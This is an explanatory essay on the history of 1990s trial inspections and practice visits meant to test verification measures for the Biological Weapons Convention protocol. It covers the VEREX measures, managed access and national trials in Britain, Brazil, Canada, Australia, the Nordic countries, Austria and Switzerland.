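# Trial inspections and practice visits for a biological weapons protocol in the 1990s

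## Why governments rehearsed biological inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It has no verification system, so no inspectorate checks compliance and no state has to open a laboratory or factory to foreign inspectors. In the 1990s the member states tried to add such a system through a protocol, an additional legal agreement, which they negotiated in Geneva from 1995 until the talks collapsed in 2001. During the 1990s the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Brazil, Austria and the Nordic countries sent trial teams into vaccine institutes, biotechnology plants and defence laboratories to find out whether a visit could show that a site was complying with the treaty, and whether the site could host one without revealing its secrets. The organisers called these rehearsals practice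 inspections, trial inspections or practice visits. All of them were trials in that nobody had accused the host of anything.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The BWC forbids biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. It does not outlaw any particular microbe or machine. For example, a veterinary company can grow weakened anthrax bacteria for a cattle vaccine in a fermenter, a closed tank where microbes multiply in warm nutrient broth, and a weapons programme could grow a lethal strain in the same tank. A freeze-dryer that turns live vaccine into a powder that keeps would do the same for a weapon agent. Even the lethal strain may be legal, since a defence laboratory needs some of it to test vaccines and detectors.

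An inspector who counts tanks and dryers therefore learns what a site is capable of, but little about how it is used. The inspector gets better evidence by checking whether the parts of the site make sense together. For example, a fermenter far too large for the vaccine's market needs explaining, as does heavy safety containment at a plant that makes a harmless product.

### VEREX and its 21 measures

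Iraq made the BWC's lack of verification a pressing matter. Its biological weapons programme became an international concern during the 1991 Gulf War, while the end of the Cold War was speeding up negotiations on a Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) with detailed inspections (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*). In September 1991 the BWC's member states set up an Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts (VEREX) to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. It met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth.

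The mandate, which appears in the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993), asked for measures that could determine whether a state was developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining agents without a peaceful justification, or the means to deliver them. It gave the experts six criteria:

1. the strengths and weaknesses of a measure, including the amount and quality of the information it provides and fails to provide;
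2. its ability to differentiate between prohibited and permitted activities;
3. its ability to resolve ambiguities about compliance;
4. the technology, material, staff and equipment it needs;
5. its financial, legal, safety and organisational implications;
6. its impact on research, scientific cooperation, industry and other permitted activities, and on the confidentiality of commercial information.

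The need to tell legal from illegal work conflicts with the need to protect companies' secrets. A visitor who sees the production strain, the process conditions and the full records is well placed to tell a vaccine from a weapon. But these are also confidential proprietary information, and much of it is know-how that no patent protects.

VEREX settled on 21 measures, twelve off-site and nine on-site. The off-site measures had limits. The experts thought a satellite was unlikely to detect a violation, because they knew of no distinctive outward signs of microbiological work. Samples taken outside a facility's fence would seldom contain anything relevant. Declarations, which are a state's formal account of its facilities and activities, would supply a baseline, but the experts doubted that any nation would declare a prohibited activity.

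The remaining measures were on-site, and trial teams later rehearsed five of them. Interviewing means asking staff what they do and comparing their answers. Visual inspection means walking through the site. Identifying key equipment means noting items such as fermenters, dryers and containment cabinets, and judging whether their capacity suits the stated work. Auditing means checking whether paper and electronic records agree with the declared purpose. If a plant bought enough nutrient broth for fifty batches but its log shows thirty, the auditor asks about the other twenty. Sampling and identification means taking material from a vessel, surface or drain and testing it for particular agents. The other on-site measures were exchange visits, medical examination, and continuous monitoring by instruments or resident staff.

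VEREX concluded that no single measure could conclusively distinguish prohibited from permitted activity. Combinations might do better, and the group examined five as examples, one of which joined interviewing, visual inspection, equipment identification, auditing and sampling. According to the auditing evaluation quoted in *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997), records, interviews and observation together let inspectors build up a picture of normal activity and assess whether it is coherent. But the experts warned that combining measures could not remove some of their limitations, and could sometimes add to them.

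The biological negotiators also had trouble defining what to declare and inspect, a problem the chemical negotiators had largely solved. The CWC sorts chemicals into schedules with quantity thresholds. According to Pearson's summary, plants making Schedule 3 chemicals, which are widely used in industry, must report production from 30 tonnes a year and become liable to inspection from 200 tonnes. VEREX found that many biological measures would need agreed lists of agents, which were difficult to construct. A tonnage limit would also be less useful for living organisms, because a state can grow more from a small culture whenever it wants.

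Governments had held two rehearsals before VEREX reported. The Netherlands and Canada jointly ran one in a large vaccine facility, and Britain ran the other in a pharmaceutical pilot plant. These governments told the other delegations that the access had not compromised commercial confidentiality. This was the organisers' own finding, and the group as a whole still listed the protection of company secrets as unresolved.

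A Special Conference of the member states took up the report in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures" and to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. The group's task was wider than inspection. Revill and colleagues list four components: definitions, stronger confidence-building measures, measures to promote compliance, and international cooperation in peaceful biology. The word "verification" became awkward, and in later sessions most Western governments spoke of enhancing confidence in compliance instead.

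### Random, clarification and challenge visits

VEREX had studied what inspectors might do at a site but had not decided what would bring them there, and governments had very different ideas about this. India proposed teams that could arrive unannounced at any site, declared or not, and have full access. Iran suggested that the World Health Organization monitor all declared facilities every year. At the Special Conference, Brazil wanted to confine routine inspections to the most sensitive sites, such as those in military defence programmes, and to add cooperative "validation visits" that would help states correct their declarations. Germany, for the European Union, proposed information visits to declared facilities alongside short-notice inspections and investigations of alleged use.

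The main division in the negotiations was between non-challenge visits, which imply no accusation, and challenge inspections, which follow from one. A non-challenge visit may be random. Suppose a state declares thirty laboratories and plants, and the inspectorate draws one by lot, a vaccine institute that nobody suspects, and sends a small team to check the declaration against the site. Because any declared site could be visited, a government that wanted to cheat would run a risk in using one. Pearson, who argued for non-challenge visits, made this point about routine chemical inspections, which may drive cheaters out of the facilities that inspectors visit. The cheaters could still move to an undeclared site.

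A non-challenge visit may also clarify a declaration. If a company declares large fermenters and high containment at a plant one year but omits the containment the next, the inspectorate can write to ask why. If the reply does not settle the question, a visit might show that the company had simply closed a production line.

A challenge inspection, which the draft BWC protocol called an investigation, begins with a suspicion and can reach undeclared sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) gives the clearest worked example, a fictional case used by an expert workshop. A doctor reports that a worker at a state-owned complex spoke of making "gas warfare agents". In an intercepted telephone call, two managers argue over missing raw materials for a defence ministry order, and infrared images show unusual work at night. The complex has declared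 nothing, so the United States names the site, states its concern and asks for inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team is due to land and must give access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

### The chemical rehearsals and managed access

Governments had already used practice inspections in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). According to *Approaching an "End-Game" in the Negotiation of the BWC Protocol* (Mathews, 2000), they carried out about seventy national trial inspections of chemical industry and reported them to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the CWC. As early as June 1991, *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991) used more than forty trials,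 at civilian and military sites, to estimate the size and cost of the future inspectorate. Some trials took place in industries close to the biological field. The news chronology printed with *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) records a Canadian trial at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec that examined, among other things, the effect on confidential business information.

Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, thought that these exercises had helped win over an industry whose representatives were "in a state of shock" when they first heard the inspection plans in 1987. He found far less of this groundwork for the BWC. Only a few states had made practice visits to biotechnology facilities, they had reported them piecemeal, and nobody had brought the participants together to compare results, as a 1991 workshop had done for the chemical trials.

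Military sites posed a harder problem than factories, because a challenge inspection could in principle reach a nuclear weapons store. The United Kingdom held six practice challenge inspections at government facilities over two years. According to the Ministry of Defence's answer in Hansard (1990), they were meant to test whether a site could demonstrate compliance while protecting legitimate national security interests. The United Kingdom reported the results to the Geneva conference in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

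The early inspections went badly. Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, describes inspectors who had to fight for every bit of access and sometimes won entry to a building only to find it empty. They grew more suspicious and demanded more access. The British hosts responded with what they called random selective access. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, they let the inspectors choose 20% of the bunkers, then covered sensitive features before the team went in. At a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components, they divided one building into some forty zones and let the inspectors choose up to 20% of them. The inspectors could not work out what the whole building was for, even though one of them was a nuclear scientist.

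Cooper held that the free choice practically ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building. But checking eight zones out of forty gives only a one-in-five chance of finding something hidden in a single zone. If the host had used five zones, the chance of checking at least one of them would be about 69%. Random access is therefore better at deterring a host from spreading illegal work through a building than at finding one small cache.

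These exercises led to managed access, in which negotiated limits on what inspectors see let a site show compliance while protecting unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention turned this practice into rules. A host may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances, or limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to parts of a site. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to address the concern about compliance by other means, and it may not use these protections to hide a violation.

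The secrets in a biological plant would often be commercial. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), explained that a firm's advantage may lie in the order in which it adds materials to a reactor or in a subtle change of temperature at one step. It estimated that bringing a new drug to market in the 1980s took about $194 million and twelve years on average. The Office nevertheless thought that companies could manage the risk with good preparation, and that treaty inspections might add only marginally to existing industrial espionage.

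A team visiting a declared vaccine plant might, for example, come to a locked room that the manager does not want to open. He says that it contains a fermenter with the company's own production strain, and that the settings on the control panel are trade secrets. The visitors want to know whether the room hides undeclared production. The manager switches off the display, covers the labels on the culture flasks and lets the team look in from the doorway. They see one small fermenter and no machine for drying or filling. This matches the declaration, but the team still does not know what is growing in the fermenter.

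The visitors then ask for more access. The host lets one of them go in and follow the pipes, then provides the batch log with the temperatures and broth recipe blacked out. The team can still read the dates, volumes and destination of each batch and compare them with purchases and deliveries. If doubt persists, the host might allow a test that shows only whether a named agent is present. The visitors now have good grounds to believe the account they were given of the room, and the company has kept its strain and settings confidential. Some doubt remains because the log may be false, the test covers only the agents on its list, and a seed culture is much easier to hide than a chemical shell.

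Cooper advised hosts to decide in advance the least they had to hide, start by offering restricted access, and then allow more up to that limit. Nobody could tell on paper where the limit would fall in a working vaccine plant, or whether inspectors who stopped there would have seen enough. A trial visit could test both by showing what the visitors learned and what the host had to reveal.

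## The British practice inspections and the joint visit with Brazil

By September 1994 the United Kingdom had held four practice compliance inspections at biotechnology, pharmaceutical and vaccine plants. British delegates summarized the results for the Special Conference that month in a three-page paper, *BTWC Practice Compliance Inspection (PCI) Programme* (1994). The pharmaceutical pilot plant that Britain had described to VEREX was probably the site of one of the four inspections.

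### Four practice compliance inspections

The programme paid most attention to plants that an inspector would find hard to assess. These were large, flexible sites that had valuable commercial secrets and could make several products and handle dangerous microbes. A plant that makes one vaccine all year has a steady pattern of purchases, batches and deliveries, so a departure from it is easy to notice. At a multi-purpose plant the pattern changes with every product, so inspectors have to ask for more explanations, and these touch on more secrets.

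British officials wanted to learn how well an inspection could check compliance at such a plant, and what trouble it would cause the company and the host government. They also wanted to know whether the company could open enough of its buildings and records to demonstrate compliance without unacceptable commercial damage.

The summary leaves out the names of the sites, the size of the teams, how much notice they gave and how long they stayed. British officials noted only that team size, escorts, briefings, safety, translation and general equipment caused no serious problems. A government could not have used the summary to estimate the cost of hosting an inspection.

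The officials found that auditing records, interviewing staff and looking over the main equipment reinforced one another, and that any single measure had little or no value by itself. Suppose that inspectors touring a vaccine plant notice a large freeze-dryer and ask about it. An operator explains that the company bought it for a product it later dropped. The inspectors can then ask for the purchase order, the records of the dropped product and the maintenance log. If the log shows heavy use since the product was dropped, they have found a discrepancy that they would have missed with only the tour and the interview.

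American industry scientists arrived at much the same method ten years later. In *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2004), they planned a five-day trial inspection that would begin with a site tour and go on to documents, interviews and the cross-checking of important facts. They called the documents "virtually the lifeblood of the inspection". Nobody had yet run the trial, so their plan supports the British design but adds no results.

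The United Kingdom concluded that a team with sufficient access could determine with confidence that a site was hiding no illegal activity. Confidence rose sharply when the inspectors could establish that the explanations they heard were consistent with each other and made technical and commercial sense, across as much of the site's work as possible.

The officials accepted that "sufficient access" would mean something different at each site, and that the degree of confidence would vary with the kind and amount of access the host gave. The summary mentions no attempt to hide a mock weapons activity for the inspectors to find. The four inspections could therefore show that a plant doing only legitimate work can demonstrate this, but not how often inspectors would miss a weapons activity.

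The officials were more cautious about proving a violation. They thought inspectors could well detect signs of illegal work but would find it hard to obtain unambiguous evidence. Most of the agents and equipment have legitimate uses, so a team would need evidence on every aspect of a site before passing judgement, which pushes inspectors to ask for more.

### What the companies wanted to protect

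Companies could usually give inspectors a good deal of physical access, but they might want to refuse it for reasons of secrecy, good manufacturing practice, or health and safety. Good manufacturing practice is the set of rules that keeps medicines clean and uniform. A visitor who walks into a sterile filling room may contaminate a batch, so the officials advised inspectors to stay out of sterile areas whenever they could get the information another way. Some rooms are also dangerous to people without the right training or vaccinations.

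Records mattered most when inspectors could not enter an area. The United Kingdom found no insurmountable obstacle to showing inspectors some of a plant's documents, and few difficulties in letting them talk to the relevant staff. It recommended that inspectors be free to interview any employee where possible, with suitable safeguards.

The officials described real conflicts between inspectors' questions and company secrets as infrequent. They arose in a fairly small number of areas where a lot of money was at stake, which differed from site to site. In most such cases the inspectors could have got what they needed indirectly. The summary gives no example of a secret or of how a team worked around it, so a sceptical company would have had to take this on trust.

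A less obvious difficulty was that pieces of information that are harmless separately can together reveal something commercially sensitive. A rival who knew the capacity of a new fermenter, the name of a supplier and the date a production line was due to open might be able to work out what the company planned to sell, how much of it and when, even if each fact alone revealed little. Managed access protects poorly against this, because a manager who considers each request separately may approve them all and so reveal the company's plans.

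The officials' main remedy was preparation. A site could substantially reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by identifying its sensitive rooms and data beforehand, sorting them by sensitivity and planning its managed access. Many of the access problems and their solutions were specific to one site, so an inspectorate could not have applied a single set of access rules at every plant.

Sampling posed a separate risk because a sample that leaves the site may contain a company's production strain, and the company cannot control what a foreign laboratory does with it. The British answer was to test on site with portable kits, which could show almost immediately whether a particular agent was present. The officials wrote that a real inspection team would find such kits extremely useful. The host could also offer its own laboratory to identify other microbes or biochemicals, although the team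 would then be relying on the party it was inspecting.

For most companies, the biggest burden was the loss of senior managers' time. A short-notice inspection takes them away from running the plant, because they are the ones who can explain its work and decide what to show. This finding supported the case for inspections, since lost working hours are easier to limit than the loss of a trade secret. But it came from a national programme, without inspectors from an international body, so companies may have been more willing to open their records than they would be in a real inspection.

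### The British case for information visits

When the government took these results to Geneva, its delegation included an official from the trade department. Michael Heseltine, the trade minister, told Parliament that the official had joined because verification could be important to biotechnology companies (Hansard, 1994). Experts from Porton Down, the British chemical and biological defence establishment, also went. According to another ministerial answer in Hansard (1994), a British initiative led the European Union to propose that a new group prepare a legally binding verification protocol by 1996, based on declarations and inspections. The conference agreed to set up a group but gave it a less specific task.

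In July 1995, at the first substantive session of that group, Britain submitted *The Role and Objectives of Information Visits*, which Pearson quotes at length. An information visit was a non-challenge visit at short notice to a declared site. The British argued that the member states would probably never agree to a protocol that had only challenge inspections. Such a protocol would also set the threshold for action too high, because a government with a minor doubt about another state's declaration would have to make a formal accusation or do nothing, and most would do nothing.

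Information visits were supposed to fill that gap. States would prepare their declarations more carefully if inspectors might check them against the site, and a potential violator would have more to fear. The inspectorate could also help governments that had trouble filling in the forms.

Another benefit Britain listed was an understanding of how each country applied its rules on safety, genetic engineering and quality control. This understanding affects whether inspectors interpret a site correctly. After the 1991 Gulf War the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's weapons programmes, and many of its chief biological inspectors were British or American. Pearson reports that Iraq handled dangerous microbes differently from the inspectors' home countries, and that UNSCOM had to learn Iraqi practice before it could assess what it saw. In a country with looser safety habits,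 an inspector used to British laboratories might see no safety cabinets and wrongly conclude that nobody there worked with pathogens.

The influence of the practice inspections is clearest in the British paper's discussion of counting. "Simple 'bean counting' of dual use agents and equipment" would not strengthen the treaty, the British wrote. Inspectors would have to make qualitative judgements about whether their information was consistent and plausible. The 1994 summary had drawn the same conclusion from the four inspections. Britain returned to the subject in December 1995 in *The role of quantitative data in measures to promote compliance*.

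Because the British approach gave up on counting, it needed inspectors whose judgement other governments would respect. If a chemical inspector finds 300 tonnes of a substance at a plant that declared 100, the discrepancy is the same no matter who reports it. But a finding that a company's account of its work is implausible depends on the inspector's experience, and the accused state can answer that the inspector does not understand the business.

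This was one reason why Britain wanted full-time professionals. An organisation could train them all to the same standard, keep their vaccinations up to date and put a team together quickly. The British also reported that industry had "an overriding preference" for such inspectors because they posed much less risk to commercial confidentiality, and that governments would benefit in the same way when protecting defence secrets. The risk is presumably lower because a borrowed expert returns to a university or company where the knowledge could be useful, while a career inspector has no such employer and would lose a career by leaking.

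In July 1996 South Africa proposed voluntary confidence-building visits by government-nominated experts rather than professional inspectors. Pearson objected that these visits would teach the future inspectorate nothing. The CSIS plan also relied on outsiders for its trials: people from industry, academics with industrial experience and retired officials. They would be screened for conflicts of interest and would sign the host company's confidentiality agreement. So at least some people from industry thought that careful selection and a contract could provide some of the safeguards Britain expected from permanent employment, at any rate for a trial at a site that had volunteered.

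Britain also argued that the visits would give full-time inspectors regular work, since it would be expensive to keep staff on stand-by for a challenge inspection that might never come. Sweden and the Netherlands added in September 1996 that, without non-challenge visits, the inspectorate would have to run an extensive programme of trial inspections to stay in practice. These are good reasons to keep an existing inspectorate busy, but they have no bearing on whether a visit would catch a violator. On that point the British relied on deterrence and on the package as a whole, writing that the visits "will not work in isolation".

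### The visit to the Instituto Butantan

Britain and Brazil tried out a non-challenge visit together at the Instituto Butantan in São Paulo, a public institute that makes vaccines and antivenoms. They reported on it to the Ad Hoc Group in July 1996, a year after the British paper on information visits. Britain was mainly interested in compliance, while Brazil also wanted visits to bring technical cooperation.

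The visit started from a declaration. According to the passages that Pearson reproduces, the two governments concluded that a non-challenge visit gives both sides a chance to discuss the declaration and correct "any omissions, inaccuracies or misunderstandings". An official filling in a form about fermenters could easily leave out one that is under repair, or enter the capacity of a single vessel where the form asks for the total. Someone reading the form in Geneva could not tell an honest mistake from concealment, but during a visit someone at the site can point to the vessel and amend the form.

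The two governments reported that the on-site measures from the VEREX list "worked exceptionally well in combination". This agrees with Britain's findings at its own plants. Both governments also thought that a visit provides information that no declaration could contain, however detailed. For instance, visitors can see whether the staff, equipment and flow of materials in a building fit its declared use for vaccine production.

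The two governments judged that the team, despite its short time on site, gained "a much better appreciation of the site's activities" without harming commercial interests or unduly inconveniencing staff. The finding is encouraging, but both governments favoured such visits, and a public institute has less to fear from competitors than a private company with a new drug in development. Leaked information may also take years to show up in a rival's product. The visit does show that a working vaccine producer could host a team without disruption.

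On compliance, the two governments claimed less for Butantan than Britain had claimed for its four inspections in 1994. They said that the declaration and the visit together "added significantly to transparency", which increased confidence that the declared activities were what the institute claimed they were. Transparency here means that outsiders understand a site better. It does not prove that the site is complying with the treaty, because a team could understand everything it was shown and still not know about a culture in a freezer it never opened.

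At the same session, the European Union, to which Britain belonged, made equally modest claims in a paper on non-challenge visits. It thought inspectors were unlikely to find concrete evidence of weapons work, but expected them to notice smaller things, such as staff who gave conflicting accounts of their work or equipment that did not suit its stated use. Other measures could then follow up these grounds for suspicion. On this view, a visit like the one to Butantan is useful even if it can never prove compliance, provided that the protocol also has a procedure for dealing with the suspicions.

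The declaration form still needed work. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists another joint paper by Brazil and Britain from the same session, containing a list of equipment that facilities should declare. The form also affects visits, because a visiting team can check a declaration only as precisely as the form allows.

### Technical cooperation and the number of visits

Brazil also saw visits as a possible way to provide the cooperation in the peaceful uses of biology that Article X of the BWC promises member states. Developing countries wanted the protocol to make that promise concrete. In July 1995 Brazil suggested that the future organisation could carry out some cooperative measures during its visits, while gathering information on biotechnology at one site or at several close together. That December it proposed that the organisation plan a programme of visits with donor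 and recipient countries.

In the Butantan report, Britain and Brazil wrote that a non-challenge visit can create a working environment that favours international cooperation, especially in fields that affect a state's ability to demonstrate its compliance. A visit could also help determine whether the state had adequate control over the relevant biological work on its territory. A government that does not know which of its laboratories hold anthrax cannot make an accurate declaration, even if it wants to. Advice on biosafety and record-keeping would help such a government and make its next declaration more reliable.

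Brazil developed the argument in September 1996. It said that a cooperative relationship with national authorities would give the organisation a fuller knowledge of biological activity in each country, and so a better chance of spotting "deviant patterns that may arouse suspicion". Brazil argued that this relationship would also give states a strong incentive to join. Advising and inspecting are in some tension, because advisers depend on the host's goodwill, which inspectors may have to risk. A team that has spent two days helping a laboratory improve its safety procedures may be slow to report discrepancies in its records.

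The idea nevertheless entered the negotiations. In September 1999 the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries) and other states proposed that a host could ask for a random visit to be extended by up to three days so that the team could give technical advice. In *Visits*, Pearson (1999) thought the British-Brazilian visit had shown the benefits of such an extension. He used this to argue against a proposal to limit random visits to biodefence sites and maximum-containment laboratories. Many countries had neither, so they would never receive a random visit or the advice that might come with it.

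The same group of states also wanted a yearly ceiling on all visits. If governments invited more assistance or clarification visits than the schedule provided for, the organisation would have to cut the number of random ones. For example, if the schedule allowed 60 random visits and 40 voluntary ones, 90 invitations would leave room for only ten random visits. Pearson pointed out that nothing in the proposal would stop the number of random visits from falling to zero. Voluntary visits, which appealed to developing countries because they offered cooperation, could thus have displaced the random visits meant to deter cheating.

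In the summer of 1996 the reports from Butantan and other practice visits had little effect on the Ad Hoc Group. The diplomat who coordinated work on compliance measures summed up the July session by noting that a key question was whether non-challenge visits "would be cost-effective and useful". Pearson complained that this did not reflect the successful trials delegations had just reported. In September the proposals for such visits were still in square brackets, which negotiators put around text they have not agreed on.

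Britain continued its trials. The United Kingdom's *Use of a simulated declaration format in a practice visit* (1997) reported on a practice visit that used a mock declaration form. A few weeks later, its *Report of a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility* (1998) described a visit to a drug research site.

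## Trials in Canada, Australia, the Nordic countries and Austria

Canada and Australia also reported trials in July 1996, at the session where Britain and Brazil described their visit to the Butantan institute. Canada's trial, at a defence laboratory, dealt with military secrets, and Australia's, at a biotechnology company, dealt with commercial ones. In 1998 the Nordic countries and Austria held rehearsals of random visits, which had by then become a separate category in the draft protocol.

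### Cross-referencing at a Canadian defence laboratory

The Canadian team made a practice non-challenge visit to a defence research establishment. Such a laboratory may lawfully hold dangerous agents, so visitors have to ask whether the quantities, equipment and daily work fit a protective programme. Negotiators already expected states to declare such facilities. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1996) lists biodefence facilities among the possible subjects of a declaration, along with chambers for testing aerosols of dangerous microbes.

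Canada found the visit practicable. Its main lesson, in the passages that Pearson quotes, was that cross-referencing data (checking one source of information against others that ought to agree with it) was the best way to clear up apparent discrepancies and also "the most effective way to address confidence overall".

Suppose a laboratory declares one aerosol chamber and twelve tests in the past year, all with a harmless bacterium. A purchase record shows that it bought sixty filters of the type the chamber uses, but each test needs only one. A technician, interviewed separately, explains that the safety cabinets in the next building take the same filters. The visitors can then count the cabinets and check the maintenance log. If the log accounts for the other 48 filters, the discrepancy is resolved. If the cabinets take a different size, the visitors can ask why the technician's explanation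 doesn't match the equipment.

This method suits a site with military secrets. The visitors in the example can work from dates, quantities and part numbers without knowing what the tests measured or how well a new detector performed. But the method relies on finding contradictions, and a government that runs the laboratory, keeps its stores and employs its staff could make all three accounts agree. This is harder to do with records from outside the site, such as a supplier's invoices.

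Pearson thought the Canadian paper gave a clear impression that the trial had confirmed the value of non-challenge visits, though he acknowledged that the Canadians had not said so explicitly. He was arguing for such visits himself, so Canada's finding about cross-referencing is firmer evidence than his reading of Canada's general attitude. Canada was wary of challenge inspections, and at the same session it submitted a separate paper on concerns about their abuse.

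The Canadians also stressed that "well-designed, coherent, and integrated" declaration forms would be central to a successful visit. If a form asks for lists of fermenters and microbes but not which microbe the laboratory grows in which fermenter, the visitors have very little to check.

In 1996 the negotiators had only begun to discuss what a declaration form should ask and had not settled which sites would have to complete one. One proposal was to include laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The BWC Ad Hoc Group noted that countries applied the standard differently, that many did not license such laboratories, and that some sites met the standard only for short periods. A laboratory might therefore have to declare itself at some times but not others, and later visitors could not easily tell whether an undeclared laboratory should have declared itself.

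*The BTWC Protocol Implementation* (Pearson, 1998) reports that Austria and the United Kingdom told a European Union seminar for the pharmaceutical industry in May 1998 that everyone agreed the declaration forms should be simple and should not ask for commercially sensitive information. This made declarations easier for companies to accept but left less to cross-reference. If a company declares only the total capacity of its fermenters, for example, a record of what it made in one of them cannot contradict the declaration. Visitors would have to ask for the missing detail at the site, which would restart the argument about secrets.

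### Production records at an Australian company

Australia held its trial at a biotechnology company's production facility and called it a routine inspection. The aim was to assess whether such an inspection could verify a declaration and deter violations, and how it would affect a commercial plant's activities. A single trial can provide direct evidence of whether inspectors can check a declaration and whether production is disrupted, but only indirect evidence about deterrence, which depends on the decisions of a government that is considering cheating.

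A company's production records are among the most useful papers for an inspector, but also among the most sensitive for the company. The Australians dealt with this by having the company open only a random sample of its records. They took the idea from random selective access, the British method for bunkers and rooms at military sites.

For example, a plant might have 200 batch records for the year, and the inspectors might draw twenty of them. The company would then reveal a tenth of its production history for the year, too little for a visitor to follow every change to the process. But because it cannot know which records the team will want, a company hiding a violation would have to prepare a convincing false version of every record that could reveal it. If ten of the 200 were false, a team drawing twenty at random would have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of them.

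Inspectors who drew the false record might still not recognise it without comparing it with purchases and deliveries. A random draw also cannot find a batch that the company never recorded. Random selection therefore needs the kind of cross-referencing that Canada recommended, but it also makes cross-referencing harder, because the record that would expose a contradiction may be among the 180 that inspectors do not open.

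According to the conclusions that Pearson reproduces, the inspection team was satisfied that a routine inspection could take place without disrupting production, and that managed access, including the random selection of records, would protect confidential information. The team could observe during the trial whether the inspection disrupted production, but its conclusion about confidentiality was partly a forecast, and the company was better placed than the inspectors to judge what a competitor could do with twenty batch records.

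From this trial, Australia concluded that routine inspections of certain types of biotechnology facility would "significantly deter violations by imposing a substantial risk of discovery". The trial gave some support to the idea that a team can learn a lot at such a plant. But the risk to a violator also depends on how often inspectors come, which a single inspection of a cooperative company could not test.

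The draft protocol of October 1998 allowed at most fifty random visits a year, divided equally among five regional groups (Feakes 1998, *Geneva meeting of the CBW Study Group*). If the states in one region declared 200 facilities, each facility would have a 5% chance of a visit in any year and about a 23% chance of at least one in five years. If a visiting team had an even chance of noticing something wrong, the risk of discovery over five years would be about 12%. Some governments might find that substantial, but it is much lower than the risk at a plant that inspectors visit every year.

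Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, many plants can receive up to two routine inspections a year. Pearson emphasised that the non-challenge visits proposed for the biological weapons protocol were not meant to be routine in this sense, and the European Union argued in March 1997 that a relatively small number would be enough to deter violations. Australia's conclusion supports the EU's argument only if rare visits would deter a violator nearly as much as regular ones.

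### Random visits in the Nordic countries, Austria and Switzerland

After the 1996 trials, negotiators began to separate the different purposes of a non-challenge visit. In September 1996, Sweden and the Netherlands argued that an inspectorate reading hundreds of declarations would find puzzling entries for particular sites, and that a random draw with a quota for each country would seldom pick those sites. They proposed a separate procedure for clarifying ambiguities, with a visit if necessary. By July 1998 the draft protocol listed random visits and clarification visits separately, along with two kinds of voluntary visit, though the names of all four were still in square brackets.

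Feakes reports that the October 1998 draft limited a random visit to two days and the team to four or six people, and that no state would receive more than ten visits in five years. A team of four would have eight person-days to tour the site, read records and interview staff. The American industry plan of 2004 allowed five days. In two days, a team at a large plant would have to decide early which buildings and records to leave out, and a host who was slow to produce documents could use up much of the team's time.

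The draft also made each visit's report confidential. This protected the host, but governments that received no report would have to trust that the visitors had looked carefully.

Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden submitted their *Report of a trial random visit to a biopharmaceutical production facility* (1998) in August 1998. A biopharmaceutical plant makes medicines with living cells or microbes, often in the same kind of closed fermenter as a vaccine plant. Austria (1998) hosted an international trial random visit on 10 and 11 August and reported on it in September. The visit lasted two days, the maximum in the October draft. The United Nations catalogue entries for the two reports give their subjects and dates but do not summarise their findings. The entries show that six governments helped organise random visits that summer, but not how much the visitors learned or what the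 hosts withheld.

The Nordic choice of site is still informative because it was unclear whether plants that made products other than vaccines would be open to random visits at all. Vaccine producers were an obvious group to declare, and the voluntary exchange of information between BWC members already covered those that made human vaccines. Other production plants were harder to define as a group. The BWC Ad Hoc Group recognised in 1996 that some had the equipment and skill to grow microbes in significant quantities, and one option was to declare every plant that made medicines by fermentation. But the negotiators feared that a broad rule would also cover food processors and makers of detergent additives. The draft of July 1998 included non-vaccine production plants among the facilities to declare.

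A further trial followed at a vaccine plant in Switzerland. The Swiss government submitted its *Report on a trial inspection based on a random visit* in June 1999, while negotiators were arguing about how many visits the organisation should make. That summer the diplomat coordinating the talks on compliance proposed an indicative total of 140 visits of all types a year. Two-thirds of them, or about 93, would be "transparency visits", another name for random ones. The figure of 93 was nearly twice the ceiling of fifty in the previous October's draft. By the autumn, according to Pearson, most negotiating states supported a package that included randomly selected visits, though they disagreed about which facilities should be subject to them.

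The proposals of September 1999 would have required the inspectorate to spread random visits over the broadest range of facilities and to make the timing of each visit unpredictable. The European Union had earlier suggested 24 hours' notice. Trials at volunteer sites are poorly suited to testing unpredictable visits, because a company that has agreed to host a trial knows that visitors are coming and has usually had time to tidy its records, brief its staff and decide what to cover up. A government could have made the test more realistic by signing up several companies and telling only one of them, a day ahead, that the team was on its way.

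### Mathews and the missing comparison

By March 2000, when Mathews reviewed the preparations for the protocol, at least twelve governments had organised or taken part in a trial. They were the United Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands, Australia, Brazil, Austria, Switzerland and the five Nordic countries. The BWC had 141 member states in late 1998, but only about sixty regularly sent delegations to the negotiations.

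Mathews had good reason to complain that nobody had brought the participants together to compare results. Canada found that cross-referencing was the best way to resolve discrepancies, but it tested this at a government laboratory. Australia found that a company could protect its secrets by opening only a random sample of its records. Nobody had established whether cross-referencing would still work when most of the records stayed closed. At a workshop, the Canadian and Australian inspectors could have discussed this or arranged a trial of both methods at one plant.

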